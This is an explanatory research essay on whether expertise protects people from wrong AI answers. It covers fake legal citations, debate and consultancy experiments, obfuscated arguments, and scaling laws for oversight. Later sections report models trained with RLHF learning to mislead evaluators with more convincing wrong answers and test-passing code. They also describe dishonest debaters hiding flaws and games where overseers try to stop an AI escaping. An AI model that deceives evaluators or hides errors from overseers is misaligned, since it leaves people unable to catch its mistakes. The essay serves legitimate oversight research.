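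The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The increase has slowed more recently. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large.

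Part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin must have added about 250 older cases after that, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These counts don't show whether experts do better than lay people, because we don't know how many filings each group prepared with AI. If self-represented people prepared twice as many as lawyers did, invented cases would appear in the two groups' filings at about the same rate.

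Senior lawyers can also miss AI errors. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a precedent that did not exist. According to an extract quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

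These cases mostly show a failure to check rather than persuasion. A search will expose an invented case, however well the AI describes it. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists, and using it takes no legal training. A lawyer who files a fake citation probably never looked it up, though the AI's fluent writing may have made checking seem unnecessary.

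The database also records people catching errors. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and they don't depend on the AI that made them. Their success is little evidence of how many fake citations get through when the other side is too busy to check or has no lawyer.

Hicks describes checks that catch several kinds of mistake in AI legal work. The last column below adds a rough estimate of how much legal training each check takes.

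| Mistake | What catches it | Legal training needed |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | None |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case carefully | Some |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | A little |
| The brief concedes too much or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A great deal |

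The mistakes that have drawn the most attention therefore take the least expertise to catch. Tools that search real legal documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Hicks also cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. As invented cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will take a lawyer's judgement to catch.

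A Delaware case shows how a lawyer's check of AI output can be superficial. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

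### Not checking, asking the same AI, and losing the argument

Professionals can fail to stop a wrong AI answer in three ways, and domain expertise bears on each differently.

Many professionals don't check AI output. The lawyers who filed invented cases knew how to look up a precedent, and the consultants who chose the wrong brand could usually have solved the problem without AI, but neither group used its expertise. More training in law or business would do little to help, because what they lacked was time, motivation or a reason to be suspicious.

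Others check by asking the AI that made the mistake. When the court in *Mata* challenged the fake cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The copies may have looked like confirmation to the lawyers, but they added no independent evidence. The 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4 in the chat were in a similar position unless they also went back to the interviews.

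Asking the same AI to check its answer can be informative if it withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and a user objects to 1,000 randomly chosen answers.

| How the model responds to objections | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Share of withdrawn answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually gives way | 160 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 22% |
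| Gives way selectively | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% |
| Never gives way | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | – |

These invented numbers show why a model that apologises and changes its answer is not necessarily easier to check than one that defends everything. When the model that usually gives way withdraws an answer, the chance that the answer was wrong rises only from 20 to 22 percent. The user learns nothing from challenging the model that never gives way. Only the selective model helps, and a user can't tell from one conversation which kind of model it is.

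The remaining failure is to check properly, reach the right view and then give it up because the AI argues well. A consultant might find the crucial passage in the interviews, raise it with GPT-4, and accept a page of calculations that explains it away. This failure matters most for whether expertise protects people from persuasion, because the expert has both the knowledge and the evidence. There is also less direct evidence about it than about the other failures. The BCG experiment found that at least 23 percent of consultants who would otherwise have been right went wrong, but that figure combines people who copied GPT-4's answer, people who asked it to confirm the answer and people who gave up the right answer after arguing with it.

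To separate them, researchers would have to record each consultant's conclusion and the evidence behind it before GPT-4 began to argue. They would also need a version of the case in which GPT-4 was right and the consultant was wrong, to test whether consultants resist only wrong arguments or any argument against their own conclusion.

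## Expert and lay judges in AI debate and consultancy

The consultants who challenged GPT-4 about the clothing brands were questioning a single AI that kept arguing for one answer. AI safety researchers deliberately set up much the same situation to learn whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Their field, scalable oversight, develops methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of more capable AI systems. Developers can also use the judges' verdicts to train the stronger system, so a judge who is persuaded by a false argument may reward the system for making it.

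Most experiments use one of two set-ups. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be false, and a judge questions the AI and then decides which answer is correct. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the true answer should usually win, even when the judge knows little about the subject.

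### One question judged both ways

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges a true and a false statement for each question. For a question about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Before hearing any argument, the judge chose one statement and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

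In a consultancy session, the AI might have to defend the false statement. It could describe the research programmes and their disappointing results, take a question from the judge, and continue for three rounds before the judge chose again. The most damaging question would be about Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who doesn't remember Concorde may instead ask for more details of the research, which the AI can easily supply.

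In a debate session, the judge reads three rounds of argument between two copies of the same model. In one debate, the debater defending the true statement mentioned Concorde and the 1973 ban in its first turn, and the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judge no longer has to recall Concorde, but has to decide which of two confident accounts to believe.

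The AI usually argues for the true answer in half of consultancy sessions, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50 percent. Some researchers instead use "open consultancy", where the AI argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway. This is closer to how people use chatbots.

### Why the judges are rarely experts

Researchers mostly choose judges who don't know the subject, because a lay person judging today's AI can stand in for a specialist judging a future system that may know more than any specialist. In a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra described in 2021, the AI's ability lies between that of a non-expert and that of an expert. The non-expert judges, and the expert supplies the correct answers used to score those judgments but isn't tested as a judge.

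One way to create the gap in knowledge is to hide a text from the judge. Several teams used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and showed the passages only to the debaters. This design rules out domain expertise, since a literature professor who hasn't read a story knows no more about its plot than anyone else who hasn't read it.

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer these questions. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues reported that judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent after consultancy with a person. When AI did the arguing, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debate and 80 percent after consultancy, not a detectable difference. The AI debaters were much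 worse than people at finding useful evidence, and quoted the story less than half as often.

Judges in that experiment were good at resisting AI consultants who argued for wrong answers. They answered correctly 87 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, with a slight bias towards rejecting the consultant's answer. The researchers suggest that the AI sometimes lied so badly that it gave itself away, which newer models may not do.

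In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from their 30 human judges. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates, compared with 60 percent without help. More persuasive models led to better verdicts in debates but worse ones in consultancy, where a skilled consultant could defend a wrong answer as well as a right one.

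Hiding the text from the judge may explain much of this success, because debaters can help just by quoting what the judge hasn't seen. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on many kinds of task, including mathematics and coding. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A specialist checking an AI's work can often see the same file as the AI, like the judges who had nothing hidden from them.

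### Judges who start with accurate beliefs

The other way to create a gap is to choose topics that the judges don't know well. Two teams did this and also recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand, which comes closer to measuring knowledge than hiding a text from them does.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each of 896 sessions, a judge decided whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned either one copy of GPT-4o (consultancy) or two (debate) that cited sources, and decided again. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

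Debate improved mainstream and sceptical judges' accuracy about equally, by 6.9 and 7.0 percentage points from before to after. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.0. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), which is the basis for the study's claim that debate helped mainstream judges most.

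The researchers' counts for consultancy can also be used to calculate RAIR, the share of wrong answers people correct when the AI is right, and RSR, the share of right answers they keep when the AI is wrong.

| Consultancy | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 77.5% (40 sessions) | 72.1% (43 sessions) |
| RSR | 39.5% (76 sessions) | 60.9% (64 sessions) |
| d′ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

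People with accurate general beliefs were therefore more likely than sceptics to give up a right answer when the consultant argued for a wrong one. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the gap in RSR, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because each judge took part in several sessions. The gap may exist because people who trust mainstream science also trust an AI that cites scientific articles.

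Judges with accurate general beliefs also didn't necessarily know much about specific claims. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right about 64.2 percent of the claims and sceptics about 62.0 percent. Someone can correctly believe that masks help against COVID-19 without knowing how a home-made cloth mask compares with a surgical one.

Carro and colleagues tied general beliefs more closely to the questions. For each of ten scientific and technical topics, they wrote false statements that fit a false belief about the whole topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the wrong account of American policy. Before the debate, people with the right general belief chose the true statement 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for people with the wrong one.

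Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people in the main debate condition. Accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent for those who started with the right general belief and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent for those who started with the wrong one. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. The second group seems to have gained more only because it had more mistakes to correct. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group, 6 of 18 in the first and 13 of 36 in the second.

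Consultancy did nothing for accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among 80 people. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73.

### What debate adds

The difference between these two groups' final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 percent, could be due to chance. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The changes judges made to their first answers are more informative and follow a similar pattern in both experiments.

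| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: wrong answers corrected | 45% | 46% |
| COVID-19 claims: right answers lost | 15% | 31% |
| Science and technology: wrong answers corrected | 35% (19 of 54) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Science and technology: right answers lost | 11% (4 of 38) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Judges kept more of their initially correct answers in debate than in consultancy, but they corrected no more of their mistakes. When a consultant argues against a correct answer, only the judge can defend it, and a judge who chose it on a hunch has little to say. In a debate, a second AI argues for it.

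Domain expertise might also keep judges from abandoning right answers, since a specialist who holds the right answer usually knows why it is right. If so, experts should gain less from debate than these judges did, because they would abandon fewer right answers when advised by a consultant. The experiments can't test this, because the judges had beliefs about the topics but no training in them.

### Panels of three

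Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges could do better than one. They sorted 216 people who had already read debates into 72 groups of three that had read the same one, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. In a separate condition where people discussed the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

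Voting helps only if the average judge does better than chance. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and they make their mistakes independently, then:

chance that the majority is right = *p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

Majority voting improves accuracy when judges are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are misled more often than not. If each judge is right 61 percent of the time, the majority is right about 66 percent of the time, but if each is right 45 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy drops to 43 percent.

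A panel of specialists would probably start with a higher *p*, but specialists who trained in the same way may share the same mistakes, in which case a second and third vote would add little. Weighting votes by confidence worked after debates because confident judges were more often right. Those with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone in the debate and human discussion conditions. But consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy, so the same weighting could give the most misled judges the most influence.

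### Researching an answer the AI has already given

In ordinary work, people often know an AI's answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, using questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. In their main study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers and reasoning were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

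GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, and the participants' final accuracy was about 74 percent. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Someone who checks three of the AI's claims and finds them true may trust its conclusion more, even if the mistake is in a fourth claim.

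Giving half of the participants a list of questions to research didn't help. But GPT-4 wrote the list, and experts thought only about 40 percent of its questions were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI output scored 73 percent, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are far too few to show that the AI held good researchers back, but the result shows that capable people could answer most of these questions without specialist help.

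An earlier study of 192 people by the same team tested something like a short debate. Some participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This made no detectable difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and the model, GPT-3.5, is now very old.

The main study also comes closer than the others to testing expertise. Participants said whether they had medical, legal or invented-language experience, and none of the three predicted how much confidence they placed in the right answers. But the analysis measured the effect of each kind of experience across all four subjects combined. If medical experience helped only with surgery, and surgery made up a quarter of the questions, the analysis would show about a quarter of the benefit on those questions. "Experience" could also mean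 anything from a summer job in a law office to a career as a barrister.

The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* reanalyzes a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

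If this explanation is right, knowledge helped because people had some information the AI lacked, not because they could find flaws in its arguments. This benefit of domain expertise will shrink as models learn more of what specialists know.

### The missing comparison

No experiment has turned up in which specialists and lay people judge the same AI debates or consultancy sessions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story, and asked them how familiar they were with detective tasks. The answers are a poor measure of expertise, because these were online participants rating their own familiarity, and reading mysteries isn't training in detection.

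For now, prior beliefs are the best available substitute for expertise, though they represent only one part of it. A judge who starts with the right answer is in the same position as an expert who has reached a correct diagnosis before the AI contradicts it. The consultancy results show that judges with nothing else to rely on often give up a right answer. When a wrong consultant argued against them, judges of the COVID-19 claims kept only about half of their right answers.

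Prior beliefs are an incomplete proxy for expertise. A surgeon who believes that an operation is safe also knows the complications, can tell a respected journal from an obscure one, and may notice that the AI has left out patients with diabetes. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, there were only two options, so a person could have the right general belief by guessing. We also learn little from prior beliefs about the drawbacks of expertise, such as the tendency to discount advice, which Logg and colleagues found in national security professionals.

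Specialists might have scored badly on some of the existing questions. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from published sources, and no specialists checked them. They counted as true the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A tissue engineer might object that printing a piece of tissue is far from printing a working kidney, and that objection would have counted as a mistake.

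A better test would recruit two kinds of specialist, such as surgeons and contract lawyers, and have both judge questions from both fields. Each group would serve as the lay judges for the other's field. Both groups would be highly educated and used to having their opinions respected, so if each judged more accurately in its own field, the result would be hard to explain by anything except domain expertise. Randomly assigning each question to debate or consultancy would also show in which of the two expertise matters more.

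### Whether expertise matters more without an opponent

A judge's expertise arguably matters more in consultancy than in debate, because in consultancy the judge has to supply the objections. A lay judge who has never heard of Concorde can't ask about it. In debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to bring it up, so the lay judge gets some of the benefit of expertise without having it.

The counterargument is that a judge who hears an objection must still work out whether it is valid. In a debate, both AIs raise objections, and the one defending the false answer will make its objections as convincing as it can. An expert may be much better than a lay person at telling valid objections from invalid ones. Experts may also recognise a flaw they would never have found on their own, and a debate gives them more chances to do so.

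A small calculation shows when each argument wins. Suppose a judge rejects a false answer only if somebody raises its flaw and the judge sees that the flaw is real:

chance of rejecting a false answer = chance that someone raises the flaw × chance that the judge recognises it

In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the opponent raises the flaw 90 percent of the time. Once someone has raised it, an expert recognises it 95 percent of the time and a lay person 60 percent. Without an opponent, an expert thinks of an easy flaw 60 percent of the time and a hard one 20 percent. For a lay person, those figures are 10 and 5 percent.

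| False answers rejected | Expert | Lay person | Benefit of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw, consultancy | 57% | 6% | 51 points |
| Easy flaw, debate | 91% | 55% | 37 points |
| Hard flaw, consultancy | 19% | 3% | 16 points |
| Hard flaw, debate | 87% | 54% | 33 points |

Expertise matters more in consultancy than in debate when experts can find the flaw in an argument themselves. When they can recognise the flaw only after someone points it out, expertise matters more in debate. As AI arguments become harder to check, experts will probably be unable to find more of the flaws on their own. The calculation leaves out true answers that judges reject by mistake. It also assumes that experts can still recognise a flaw when it is pointed out, which may not be true for very long or technical arguments.

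Experiments with AI judges support the idea that recognising a sound objection itself takes ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, judges did better with a critic than with a consultant defending its own solution, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

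Where debate failed, judges tended to summarise what the critic had written without testing it. In one of these combinations, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when it had one. Where debate succeeded, further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of the critic's first objection.

If these results carry over to people, experts could get more out of a debate than lay people, because they should be better at checking a critic's claims. But they also need the critic less, and an expert who is already as good as the critic may gain nothing. This is only a hypothesis about people, because the results cover just five combinations, all between AI models.

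Liu and colleagues provide evidence that an opposing debater doesn't fully protect lay judges. They rewrote one side of each debate to use a rhetorical trick, such as extra length, unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy, and left the other side unchanged. The tricks moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Looking for the right kind of evidence, which professional training teaches, may help, but judges may also have found physical evidence easier to use in the easier stories.

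The data on COVID-19 claims fit the view that a judge's background matters more in consultancy than in debate. Across all consultancy sessions, mainstream judges lost 36 percent of their right answers and sceptics lost 25 percent. The presence of an opponent in debates narrowed this gap, with losses of 13 and 17 percent respectively. Mainstream judges did worse in consultancy even though they were better informed, at least in their general beliefs.

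Debate may also help experts who discount all AI advice. In consultancy, they will reject many right answers, as the experts in the endoscopy study did. In a debate, each answer has an AI defending it, so distrusting AI gives them no reason to prefer either one. They can still cling to their first opinion, but one AI will argue against it while another defends it.

That advantage depends on one of the two answers being right, as one always was in the experiments with human judges. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a coding test in which AI judges could also decide that both solutions were wrong. When both were wrong, the judges reached that verdict only 11 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 62 percent after hearing from two consultants who didn't respond to each other. The researchers think that watching two models answer each other's objections led the judges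 to assume that one of them must be right. A lay person may easily make the same assumption, and someone who knows the field well enough to think of a third answer has a better chance of avoiding it.

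## Whether experts can check arguments beyond their own competence

In the debate experiments, the judges knew less than the AI because the researchers hid a text from them or chose an unfamiliar topic. A specialist could often have closed that gap. As AI systems improve, specialists will more often have to review arguments that nobody in their field could have produced. The case for relying on their review has four premises:

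1. Checking an argument is easier than producing it.
2. If an argument is wrong, the flaw lies in some step that the expert can see.
3. Flawed steps look worse to an expert than sound ones.
4. The expert has time to look.

If all four were true of every argument, a specialist could supervise an AI far more capable than any person, but each is true of only some arguments.

### Is checking easier than producing?

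Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone who is given them can check them by multiplying. In this case, checking the answer takes almost none of the skill needed to find it.

Many scientific questions are different. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Guessing would have scored 25 percent.

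The outsiders usually failed to pick the right answer from four options. On these questions, recognising a right answer seems to take much of the knowledge needed to work it out. But the participants saw answers without supporting arguments, and a good argument can make a right answer easier to verify, just as being given the two factors of a large number makes its factorisation easy to check.

Specialists no longer have the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. The best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* is 95.45 percent, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores are close to the maximum. The specialists' 65 percent isn't directly comparable, because it covers all 448 questions, while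 the Diamond set keeps only those that both specialist reviewers answered correctly. Even so, the models' lead is a problem for using specialists as the standard. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* says the old method of building such tests, which relied partly on human experts being better than AI, is obsolete.

Experiments with AI models suggest that a weaker model can do well at checking a stronger one's answers on one set of questions and fail on a harder set. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer questions while a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its answers and then accepted or rejected them. The table counts answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set of questions from many academic fields.

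| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | −0.2 |

Haiku was good at telling right answers from wrong ones on GPQA Diamond, but no better than chance on the harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable checker, still told them apart on the harder set with a d′ of about 1.0 when it reviewed answers from GPT-5.5. Human specialists may check differently from Haiku, but they could have the same difficulty with questions far enough beyond their knowledge.

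### Can the expert find the flawed step?

An expert may understand every sentence of an argument and suspect that its conclusion is false, yet be unable to say where the argument goes wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debates between people, many of them about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

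An obfuscated argument has many steps but only a few flawed ones, so checking steps at random will probably miss the flaws. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which is also true of the steps in a long, sound argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of the example, a dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime by choosing some number X below the square root and making two claims:

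- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. One of them must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factor is. Anyone who could always identify the false claim could repeat the exercise with new values of X, halving the range each time, until they found the factor.

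Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could point out that proving a number isn't prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by arguments about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, which they couldn't tell from honest arguments by their form.

They also describe how to build such arguments. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends it with further claims chosen the same way. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer has made several false claims that help defend it, without knowing which ones are false.

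Long honest arguments are also hard to trust because small doubts about individual claims add up. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a judge is 99 percent sure of each of 30 claims and the doubts are unrelated, the judge can be only about 74 percent sure that all 30 are true. With 100 claims, that falls to about 37 percent.

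An expert who already knows the answer from another source can reject a wrong argument without finding the error. A physicist who has solved many problems about trains can do this with an argument about trains, but may be unable to convince anyone else. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write an argument that a lay person could verify. Obfuscation is most dangerous when the expert has no independent way to reach the answer.

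An AI can't always make an argument checkable by writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people could judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when there is a short version that another AI could judge.

Barnes and Christiano wrote their own examples and didn't report a systematic test of whether outside physicists could find the flaws. Their work shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often an AI would produce them or how often a specialist would miss the error.

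### Do flawed steps look worse?

Experts usually look hardest at steps that seem wrong. This works if errors leave visible signs, such as a contradiction or an implausible number. But developers often train models on human approval, and that training can remove the signs without removing the errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for answers that people would approve of. Asking people about every answer is too expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict human approval and use its predictions as the reward.

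For one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. For the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

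| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they didn't become careless.

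The mistakes were harder to see after RLHF. The first model had sometimes defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other. Its arguments became more consistent, and the evidence it made up became more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on tests, which the code was good at passing. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3 percent of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

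Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of expertise, and they used small models that are now very old. But the Python programmers had relevant training, so the programming result is some evidence that competence alone doesn't prevent the problem. Specialists with several hours might have caught many more errors.

Training an AI can reduce the share of its errors that an expert catches, even if the expert is as careful and skilled as before. Suppose an expert catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones, and an AI makes 80 obvious and 20 subtle errors in a large batch of answers. In the table below, which uses these invented numbers, training either corrects 72 of the obvious errors or turns them into subtle ones.

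| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 |
| Training corrects 72 errors | 8 | 20 | 9 of 28 (33%) | 19 |
| Training makes 72 errors subtle | 8 | 92 | 16 of 100 (16%) | 84 |

The expert catches a smaller share of errors whether training corrects errors or only hides them. If training corrects them, fewer get past the expert, so the lower success rate is not a concern, but if it only hides them, more than three times as many get through. The experiment by Wen and colleagues looks more like the second case, because the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. When the researchers rewarded models for being right instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

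### Is there enough time?

A long argument can defeat a reviewer who is very good at judging individual steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed. An expert who looks at the flawed step has a 95 percent chance of flagging it, and wrongly flags a sound step only 1 percent of the time. Out of 999 sound steps, the expert will flag about ten. The chance that any particular flagged step is the flawed one is then:

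0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 9 percent

A sound argument of the same length would also produce about ten flags, so the expert can't tell sound arguments from flawed ones by counting flags. An expert who rejected every argument with a flag would reject almost every sound argument.

Rechecking the 11 or so flagged steps can help a great deal. If the expert is as accurate the second time, and any new mistakes are unrelated to the old ones, the chance that a step flagged twice is flawed rises to about 90 percent. But an expert who misunderstood a step the first time may well misunderstand it again.

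The expert also has to check all 1,000 steps, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. An expert with time for only 100 steps, chosen at random, has less than a 10 percent chance of flagging the flaw. Concentrating on steps that look suspicious fails if the AI's training has made the errors look normal.

The example also depends on any flaw being within a single step. An argument about drug safety might use "response" to mean a smaller tumour in one step and longer survival in another. Each step could be correct by itself, and only someone who compared the steps would see the problem.

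### Oversight across a wider gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games, with one side trying to get away with something and an overseer trying to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. In a game between two players, the overseer's chance of winning is:

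1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers rated each model's skill in a game separately from its general ability, because general ability may help more in some games than others. They took the general ability ratings from a public website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

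They then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model whose general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's. They allowed the overseer to supervise a slightly stronger model, which could then supervise an even stronger one, and so on up a chain. Even with the best number of links, most of the estimates were low.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
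| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in a debate would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks beside the much lower results for the others. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

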